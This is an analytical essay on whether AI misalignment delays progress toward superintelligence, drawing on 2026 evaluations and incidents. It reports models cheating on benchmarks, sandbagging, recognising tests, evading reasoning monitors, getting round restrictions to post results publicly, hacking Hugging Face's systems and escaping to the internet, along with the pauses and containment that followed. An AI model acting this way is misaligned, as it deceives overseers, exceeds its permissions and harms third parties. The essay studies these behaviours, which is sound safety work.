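Some loss of ability therefore seems likely, though alignment as such may not be the cause. Almost any narrow training can make a model forget other things. One of the agents in the study noted this in the group's shared literature survey, citing work from 2025 and 2026 which found that models forget more the further training moves them from their original state. That would explain why pretraining text helped InstructGPT, and it suggests that teaching a model any new habit would cause a similar loss.

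Even a real alignment tax can delay a developer only briefly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer who gave up a tenth of its effective compute for alignment would run about 17 days behind one who didn't, and one who gave up half would run about three and a half months behind. The lag stays the same from year to year unless the tax grows.

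Alignment also requires labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers' documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. Growth picked up after a July security incident at the AI company Hugging Face. The increase came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who moved from other work. How much the move slowed progress depends on what those researchers would have achieved otherwise and whether their alignment work made other research easier to trust.

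### Whether alignment has risen with capability

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, became nervous in early 2025 because the first models to receive a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, behaved badly. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes how the trend then reversed. His best measure is automated auditing, in which an AI agent tries to make a model misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another model scores the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much more aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over the same period.

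The computer scientist Boaz Barak reaches a similar view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He holds that models have become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. He calls the graphs fake because they show his intuitions rather than data, so they add only an informed opinion to Leike's scores.

One reason to expect capability and alignment scores to rise together is that a model has to understand an instruction before it can follow it. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, says that pretraining on human text produces a model that understands human values "fairly innately". But a model can understand a value without acting on it. Developers also worked hard on both capability and alignment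 in 2025, so the scores would have risen together even if neither affected the other.

Leike himself gives most of the credit to deliberate work. He found simple interventions very effective. Some example data, training prompts and a reward model built from synthetic data reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour to essentially zero. He adds in a footnote that it would also be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was "just as smart and agentic". This is an expert's judgement rather than an experimental result, but if he is right, the orthogonality thesis holds for trained systems as well as for possible ones.

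A more basic objection to the alignment scores is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only under test would score as well as one that always behaves well. Anthropic's researchers looked inside Opus 4.5 to estimate the effect, and removed a set of training data that had made the model more likely to notice tests. The resulting model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less. If it had been behaving well only because it noticed tests, it would be expected to misbehave more. Leike concludes that test awareness explains only a small part of the progress, but says he can't speak for other companies' models. Barak warns that if models began to scheme, their awareness of their situation would make alignment hard even to measure.

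The other main objection is that the measurements come from models that people can still supervise. Leike calls this doing alignment "on easy mode". Once models do things that people don't understand, he expects alignment research to resemble improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. A rising trend from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about a superintelligence's goals, even if every measurement is correct.

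OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is another sign that capability and alignment don't have to rise together from one release to the next. Leike had judged an earlier model in the same series, GPT-5.2, to be about as aligned as Opus 4.5. But when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI also shared reports of internal incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions.

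METR was partly reassured by the model's visible faults, because they suggest that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. For example, suppose an auditor thinks a model is 50% likely to be well aligned, 40% likely to misbehave openly, and 10% likely to misbehave only when nobody is looking. Well-aligned models and models that hide their misbehaviour both pass the audit 90% of the time, while openly misbehaving models pass 30% of the time. If the model passes, the chance of good alignment rises to 68%, the chance of open misbehaviour falls to 18%, and the chance of hidden misbehaviour rises to 14%.

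### How cheating changes a capability estimate

A model's goals can distort measurements of its capability as well as its alignment. The clearest case is METR's attempt to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, a measure that many forecasters extrapolate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. A model usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it can do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

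METR finds the horizon by paying skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and recording how long they take when they succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half.

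Cheating, as METR defines it, means raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in several tasks, for instance by finding source code that revealed the expected answer. METR could count those attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
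| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Too far beyond METR's reliable range to be useful |

For example, a model might make ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours, solving three honestly, cheating on five and failing two. Its success rate is 30% if researchers count cheating as failure, 60% if they discard the attempts that involved cheating, and 80% if they count cheating as success. With b set to 1, the formula gives horizons of about 9, 30 and 80 hours for these rates.

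Each treatment relies on a doubtful assumption. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success assumes that exploiting a bug shows the same ability as doing the work. Discarding it assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample, but a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. In this case, discarding also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

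METR called none of the figures robust. They depend on how METR counted cheating and whether it noticed all of it, and the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that researchers have often had to guess how long people would need for the very long ones. Even for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, where cheating wasn't the issue, the estimate of about 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication,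 though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

The choice between these figures greatly affects any forecast extrapolated from them. METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, going from 11.3 to 71 hours takes about 11 months, and going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 20 months. Two forecasters with the same trend line and test results could therefore disagree by more than a year and a half about when AI will reach some longer horizon, only because they treat cheating differently.

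Cheating can change the actual date too, if it makes a system's research less useful. In documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of GPT-5.6 "fabricating research results". How long such a problem delays progress depends on how hard it is to fix. If a model cheats on tasks it could do honestly, a developer who finds an easy way to stop it will suddenly get more useful work out of the same model, and a forecaster who counted every cheat as a failure will have predicted too late a date. If it cheats because it can't do the tasks, giving it better goals would only make its limits easier to see.

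Some evidence suggests that developers have a lot of control over how often their models cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built to measure how often models take forbidden shortcuts. The rates were 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, said that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. Differences this large also complicate trend lines that join different companies' best models, because part of the apparent change in ability could be a change in how often the models cheat.

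Cheating is only one reason why test scores overstate what models can do in practice. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of real research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. That puts their 50% horizon on such work at no more than a few hours, well below the lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour tidy tasks with answers a machine can check. Real research is messier, so even a perfectly honest model would find it harder. A forecaster who attributed the whole gap to bad goals would overestimate how much fixing those goals would improve models' performance on real research.

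### Automated alignment researchers

If AI systems can do alignment research, developers may not have to choose between better goals and faster progress. Chen and colleagues designed their August 2026 study to test this. They picked ten failures that researchers already know how to measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with a harmful request that someone has disguised (a "jailbreak")
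- obeying instructions hidden in a document or other data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The procedure was as follows:

1. Four other agents survey the existing research and write up what they find.
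2. Each of the five chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it, and they start again.

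The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Chen and colleagues measure improvement as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a model closes, so a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. They combine the results from three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An agent therefore can't succeed by raising its score on one test and neglecting the others.

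The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and did well in nearly all the open-ended audits. When an agent trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of work, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not change their performance.

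Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison between people and agents as a direct contest, mainly because the agents could see their scores and revise their ideas hundreds of times, while the people could do neither. In another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they call the human proposals "one-shot" methods. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the capability check, though a second attempt might have.

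The agents also had more chances to be lucky, because their result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, whereas people supplied about four. If chance typically moves a score by 2 points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look more than 5 points better than it is, and the best of four only about 2 points better. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better than the 28 people in the study. The authors conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

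Chen and colleagues searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others had imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or misdescribed a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result. The rate is low, but the researchers point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on high scores could manipulate the evaluation itself.

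### Whether ability is what holds alignment research back

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, disputes a popular conclusion from results like these. In what the paper calls the "big" version of the claim, only the ability of AI systems limits automated alignment research, so the research will speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. Some forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months. The paper argues that the main constraint is structural barriers, not a lack of intelligence, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

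Parts of the automated-researcher study support this. People chose the ten failures and built the tests, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it. Results also varied with how the agents' work was organised. On sycophancy, agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. Removing the survey of earlier research reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents were equally intelligent in every case, but each comparison relies on single runs, so the differences could be partly chance.

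Costs support the same conclusion. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding training chips, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. If an agent takes two hours to produce a result and a person takes one hour to check it, checking accounts for about 95% of the cost. Cheaper or smarter agents would barely reduce the total, but it would fall sharply if people could trust agents' results without checking them.

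Yet models still seem to lack the ability to do some of the work that people do now. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, tested how well models can do AI research, and one task was to design new evaluations of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. People had to design good tests for the automated alignment researchers, and a model with better judgement could take over more of that work. The position paper therefore makes a more convincing case against relying on intelligence alone than for the claim that intelligence has stopped mattering.

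Both kinds of limit have the same effect on speed. Suppose designing and checking tests takes a quarter of the time in an alignment project, people do all of it, and AI makes everything else 20 times faster. The project as a whole then goes only about 3.5 times faster:

1 / (0.25 + 0.75/20) ≈ 3.5

If the same human work takes up only 5% of a capability project, that project goes about 10 times faster. Alignment would fall behind even though AI helped equally with the parts of both kinds of research that it could do. Chen and colleagues expect something like this because the feedback that capability research relies on is easier to get, while some alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked for days.

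The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the problem. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, he separates empirical work, which experiments can check, from conceptual work, which people can judge only by thinking about it. He expects AI to automate the empirical work first and then help find ways to check the conceptual work. He also notes that weak evaluation slows capability research too, so companies have a commercial reason to improve it.

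Leike thinks researchers can compensate for a model's poor judgement by having it try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. A reader of his post pointed out that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all make the same one. Repeating the experiment would then only make a wrong result look more certain.

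### Whether models hold back on AI research

The models discussed so far try to get a high score, whether fairly or by cheating. A model whose values led it to oppose a piece of research might instead refuse the work, sabotage it, or "sandbag" (deliberately do worse than it can). Carlsmith considers sabotage and sandbagging serious ways automated alignment research could fail. He argues from what a power-seeking system would have reason to do, and does not estimate how often existing models do it.

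The experiments on cheating offer little help here because Chen and colleagues looked for agents that broke rules to score higher, and an agent that quietly put in less effort would have broken no rule. METR's time horizon would understate the ability of a model that failed on purpose, which is the opposite of the problem that GPT-5.6 Sol exposed. Studies that tell a model to underperform and then check whether anyone notices test whether it can hold back, but not whether its own values would ever lead it to. Together, these studies provide too little evidence to estimate how much unwillingness slows AI research.

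A direct test would give a model pairs of equally difficult tasks that differ only in their purpose, such as speeding up the training of its own successor and speeding up a weather forecast. If the model did worse on the successor tasks, its goals would be a likely reason. Researchers would need around 1,600 tasks of each kind to reliably detect a 5-percentage-point difference when the model succeeds about half the time.

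Chen and colleagues ran one experiment resembling the situation in Salib's argument, in which an AI has reason not to help build something more capable than itself. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model (158 against 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks). Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which contained only about 2,400 examples, the stronger model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

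Sonnet 5 didn't refuse the work, but Salib's argument is about successors with different goals. The task here was to train a stronger model to behave as Anthropic wants, which is also how Anthropic had trained Sonnet 5 to behave. An AI that cared about its own goals would have had little reason to object. A harder test of willingness would ask a model to help train a successor towards goals that conflict with its own.

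## What happened when developers found unwanted goals in 2026

Forecasters need to know how models behave in experiments, and also how people respond when they dislike the results. Several times in 2026, AI companies caught their own systems doing things nobody had authorised, and stopped part of their work. The companies could observe only what the systems did, so any "unwanted goal" in these cases is inferred from behaviour.

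### A model that kept going

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, built to work on its own for very long periods, had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes what else the model did while staff were trying it out. In one test, staff told it to share its results only on the company's internal chat. But the test's public instructions asked entrants to post results on a public website, and the model spent an hour getting round its restrictions to post them there. On another occasion it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised the attempt from a security check. Earlier models had usually given up when a restriction blocked them.

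OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that could pause a session. It then restored limited access. The company doesn't say how long the withdrawal lasted, but says that access had been back for "several weeks" by July 20. If the withdrawal began no earlier than the May announcement, and "several" means at least three, it lasted six weeks at most. OpenAI plainly withdrew the model because of its conduct, but this probably had little effect on the company's research because the model had only been in limited use.

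The unauthorised posting also helped other people's research. It contained a faster way to train a small language model, and other entrants in the same public contest saw it before OpenAI took it down. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The case shows that a misaligned system can speed up research by publishing methods its developer would have kept private, though one training technique hardly changes the date of superintelligence.

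### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to get into the program that graded its work. This was reward hacking that spread to another company's computers. The models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected an isolated test environment to contain them (Business Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*).

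According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest reinforcement-learning run restarted on August 28, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

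OpenAI's two-week pause was the first time it had paused training over safety concerns. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over such concerns, but the company had already paused internal use of its long-horizon model. Before work resumed, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly, extended its monitoring and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training.

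Anthropic, too, paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations, according to its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Amodei, who runs the company, acknowledges that its models had been involved in similar but less severe incidents. The pause covered only part of Anthropic's training, so it must have slowed the company's research less than stopping all of it for the same period would have.

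### Bad conduct and dangerous ability

OpenAI had another reason to hold back in August. On August 7 it concluded that Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability under its own safety rules. Roughly, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* notes that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI still began monitoring all of Astra's tool use, kept many Astra workloads paused until they met a new security standard, and at release gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking skills. The Next Web (2026) attributes the delay in Astra's release solely to its cyber capability.

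One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether a perfectly aligned model with the same ability would have caused the same delay. The limits on who may use Astra's hacking skills would still have been necessary, because a criminal could ask an obedient model to attack somebody. The training pause after the Hugging Face incident would have been unnecessary, because aligned agents would have kept to their test. OpenAI gives both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model as reasons for the delays to Astra's own training, but doesn't say how much of the delay was due to each.

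Conduct and ability also multiply each other:

P(breach) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted)

A model that attempts a break-in 50% of the time and succeeds in 2% of its attempts has the same 1% chance of a breach as a model that attempts one 2% of the time and succeeds in 50% of its attempts. Developers may therefore need to be just as careful with a better-aligned model if it is also more capable. Astra fits this pattern. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none, yet OpenAI put Astra under its strictest controls.

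### The September pause

On September 20 OpenAI discovered that a research model had used a configuration error to get onto the internet and contact an outside chatbot. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on October 1. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, but the September 20 date in The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* fits an 11-day pause.

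Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection. OpenAI fixed these and concluded that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. About three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported several more vulnerabilities.

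OpenAI also cut its most capable models off from the live internet during training and gave them stored copies of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company plans to keep this restriction until its safeguards improve but hasn't said what improvement would be enough.

The evidence for restarting was mostly about containment. OpenAI didn't claim to have fixed whatever led the model to break its limits, and it cited the current state of alignment research as one reason to keep its models offline. Improving containment took days, but nobody knows how long it would take to make a model's goals reliable. As long as developers can rely on containment instead, even serious misalignment may cause only short delays. Delays would be longer if containment stopped working or made research much more expensive. So far it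 doesn't seem to have made research much more expensive, since OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

In late September OpenAI also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release on September 3. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). No other delay in 2026 was so clearly caused by a model's conduct. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, gives October as the planned release date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an update. OpenAI continued to update other models in the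 meantime, as its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, shows.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the document that reports the company's safety tests, came out on the day of the release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its main results:

- GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.
- It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.
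- It showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.
- In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.
- It became worse at resisting jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses.

These results are not strong evidence that OpenAI had solved the problem that stopped GPT-6.1. One of OpenAI's two complaints about that model concerned how it reported its work, and on a related test GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. GPT-6.2 Astra might still be much better than GPT-6.1, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't establish that. OpenAI also relied on expanded monitoring, stronger containment of its internal training and tighter limits on access. Mowshowitz doubts that these would be enough "if it mattered most". He also argues that OpenAI is falling behind if alignment scores only stay level, because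 he expects the challenge to grow and models to recognize more tests as tests.

GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It is better at AI research than the previous model and, on OpenAI's own tests, about as well aligned.

### How much time the delays cost

| What stopped | Cause | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of OpenAI's long-horizon model | Conduct | Undisclosed, probably six weeks at most |
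| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Mainly conduct | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Conduct and ability | Until August 28, probably less than six weeks |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Mainly conduct | Several weeks |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | Conduct | 11 days |
| Release of an update to GPT-6 Astra | Conduct | Two and a half to seven weeks |
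| General access to Astra's advanced hacking skills | Ability | Still limited in November |

Adding up the last column would overstate the loss, because several of the delays overlapped and none stopped everything. A company can also hold a model back from customers while its own researchers use it, so a late release need not delay the next model at all. A better estimate multiplies the length of each pause by the share of progress that stopped:

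time lost = length of pause × share of progress that stopped

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days. If they halved its progress during that time, OpenAI lost about 12 days of progress. A high estimate is 50 days, if the largest run stopped on July 20, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and nothing useful happened until the run restarted 39 days later. That total includes the September pause.

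The new safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 20% overhead on all of OpenAI's computing power would put the company about 29 days behind where it would otherwise be. Monitoring could therefore delay OpenAI as much as the pauses did. Adding those 29 days raises the high estimate of OpenAI's total delay to 79 days, so the range is roughly two to eleven weeks.

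The delay to the industry could be smaller than the delay to the company that paused. Forecasters of superintelligence usually care about when the first company builds it, and a pause at one company doesn't change that date if an equally advanced rival keeps working. Anthropic was close enough to OpenAI for this to matter, though Anthropic also paused some training.

Losses of this size are hard to find in the data. In a September 2026 note on its capabilities index, Epoch AI estimated that the best score grows by about 14 points a year, so a loss of two to eleven weeks would lower it by between half a point and three points. Epoch has also revised an older model's score by 0.4 points between editions, about as much growth as an 11-day pause would prevent. It scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The trend predicted about 165, so Astra scored slightly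 above it despite the August pause. Without the pause, Astra might have been released earlier or scored higher. In November, Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's latest model, on the index. He found too few data points on OpenAI's own version of the index to tell whether progress was on or above trend.

Other measures kept rising. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work and cost less than a third as much to run. OpenAI released the two models less than eleven weeks apart, with the September pause in between.

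Researchers have no group of similar companies that found the same behaviour and carried on, so they have nothing to compare with the companies that paused. A handful of incidents in about six months, most of them at one company, can't replace that comparison. Nobody can observe how quickly OpenAI would have progressed if its agents had not interfered with Hugging Face.

The companies also supply most of the evidence about themselves. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for the time lost. A company has a reason to announce a pause, because pausing makes it look careful, and a strong reason to keep quiet if it notices bad behaviour and does nothing. Public cases may therefore exaggerate how often misalignment leads to delay. Companies may also have made small, unannounced delays, which would have the opposite effect.

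### The release of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though testers had told the company that they couldn't tell whether it was safe, according to Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours. Rodriguez reports that Astra could detect about half the time that it was taking a test, and that it wrote down much less when testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning.

She doesn't name the testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists two outside evaluators of the model's alignment, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI's statements support a weaker version of her claim. Transformer quotes the company's admission that, if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as being "very worried" that Astra was doing this on safety-related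 tasks it disliked. His worry is relevant to whether models will do research that conflicts with their goals, but it is not a measurement. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

OpenAI did have evidence in Astra's favour. Its *Safety Overview* reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it evaded monitoring mainly in tests that told it to. But a clean test record doesn't rule out a fairly high rate of bad behaviour. If a model makes no attempt to break its limits in 100 independent tests, its true rate of such attempts could be as high as about 3%. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, its rate outside tests could be even higher.

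In 2026 OpenAI stopped work when it saw systems misbehave, but released Astra despite doubts about the model's safety that it couldn't resolve. If other developers do the same, delays will depend on how much misalignment they can see. Models that get better at recognising tests would then cause fewer delays even if their goals stayed the same, so forecasters should not assume that delays will grow as AI becomes more dangerous.

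The safety checkpoints that Rodriguez discusses could reverse this. A company would have to prove that it could control a model before making it more capable, so doubt alone would be enough to stop development. She likes the logic but thinks today's safety tests aren't good enough to support it. If regulators applied the rule strictly anyway, development would have to wait until the tests improved.

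### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for a slowdown. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, and progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The speed of progress might justify caution even if no system had yet misbehaved, so the slowdown he wants would be only partly a response to AI systems' goals.

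His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify that each side complies.

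Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time for alignment, though he doesn't want to halt training. He considers a slowdown more useful now than in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about these dangers. Even one extra year would be more than four times the highest estimate of the time OpenAI lost in 2026.

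Competition makes a delay that long unlikely if companies act alone. While one company holds back, its rivals can release better models and attract its customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from listing on the stock market. Bloomberg describes the two as competing intensely for business customers. A longer delay might have put OpenAI's fundraising and business customers at risk, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI hurried the release.

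Pausing would set a company back further if AI research were automated. At present, a company that stops for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI systems could do all of its research at three times today's pace, the same pause would leave the company behind by three months of research at today's pace. Companies could therefore have the least incentive to pause during rapid self-improvement, which is when Amodei most wants them to slow down.

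An agreement could remove much of that penalty by slowing every company at once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace "across labs and across countries". Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. The only step Anthropic has committed to taking alone is admitting outside evaluators. They could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but admitting them doesn't oblige a company to make that promise.

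## Forecasts that extrapolate technical progress

Forecasters who extrapolate technical trends often set aside the possibility of a slowdown like the one Amodei proposed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) do so openly in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published on November 10. They forecast that AI will probably outdo human AI researchers in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also believe that companies are not on track to align such an AI. This belief is one of their reasons for wanting a pause, but it doesn't make their forecast dates later.

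### From present systems to TED-AI

The forecast is about two levels of AI ability. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather replace all its human researchers with automated ones than have the world's best human team without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It might be only slightly better, so it is not necessarily a superintelligence, though people who argue about the forecast often treat the two as the same.

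The AI Futures Model, the project's simulation of AI research, gets from present systems to these levels roughly as follows:

1. Progress depends on computing power and research labour. Labour includes writing code, and also "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and judging what they show.
2. AI systems take over more and more of the coding until they reach the level of the automated coder.
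3. Their research taste improves too. Once they do all the coding and have better taste than the best human researchers, they amount to a SAR.
4. Throughout, automation makes research faster, which brings the next improvement sooner.
5. The same process continues after SAR until it produces TED-AI.

These inputs are all capability factors. None of the steps depends on what a system wants.

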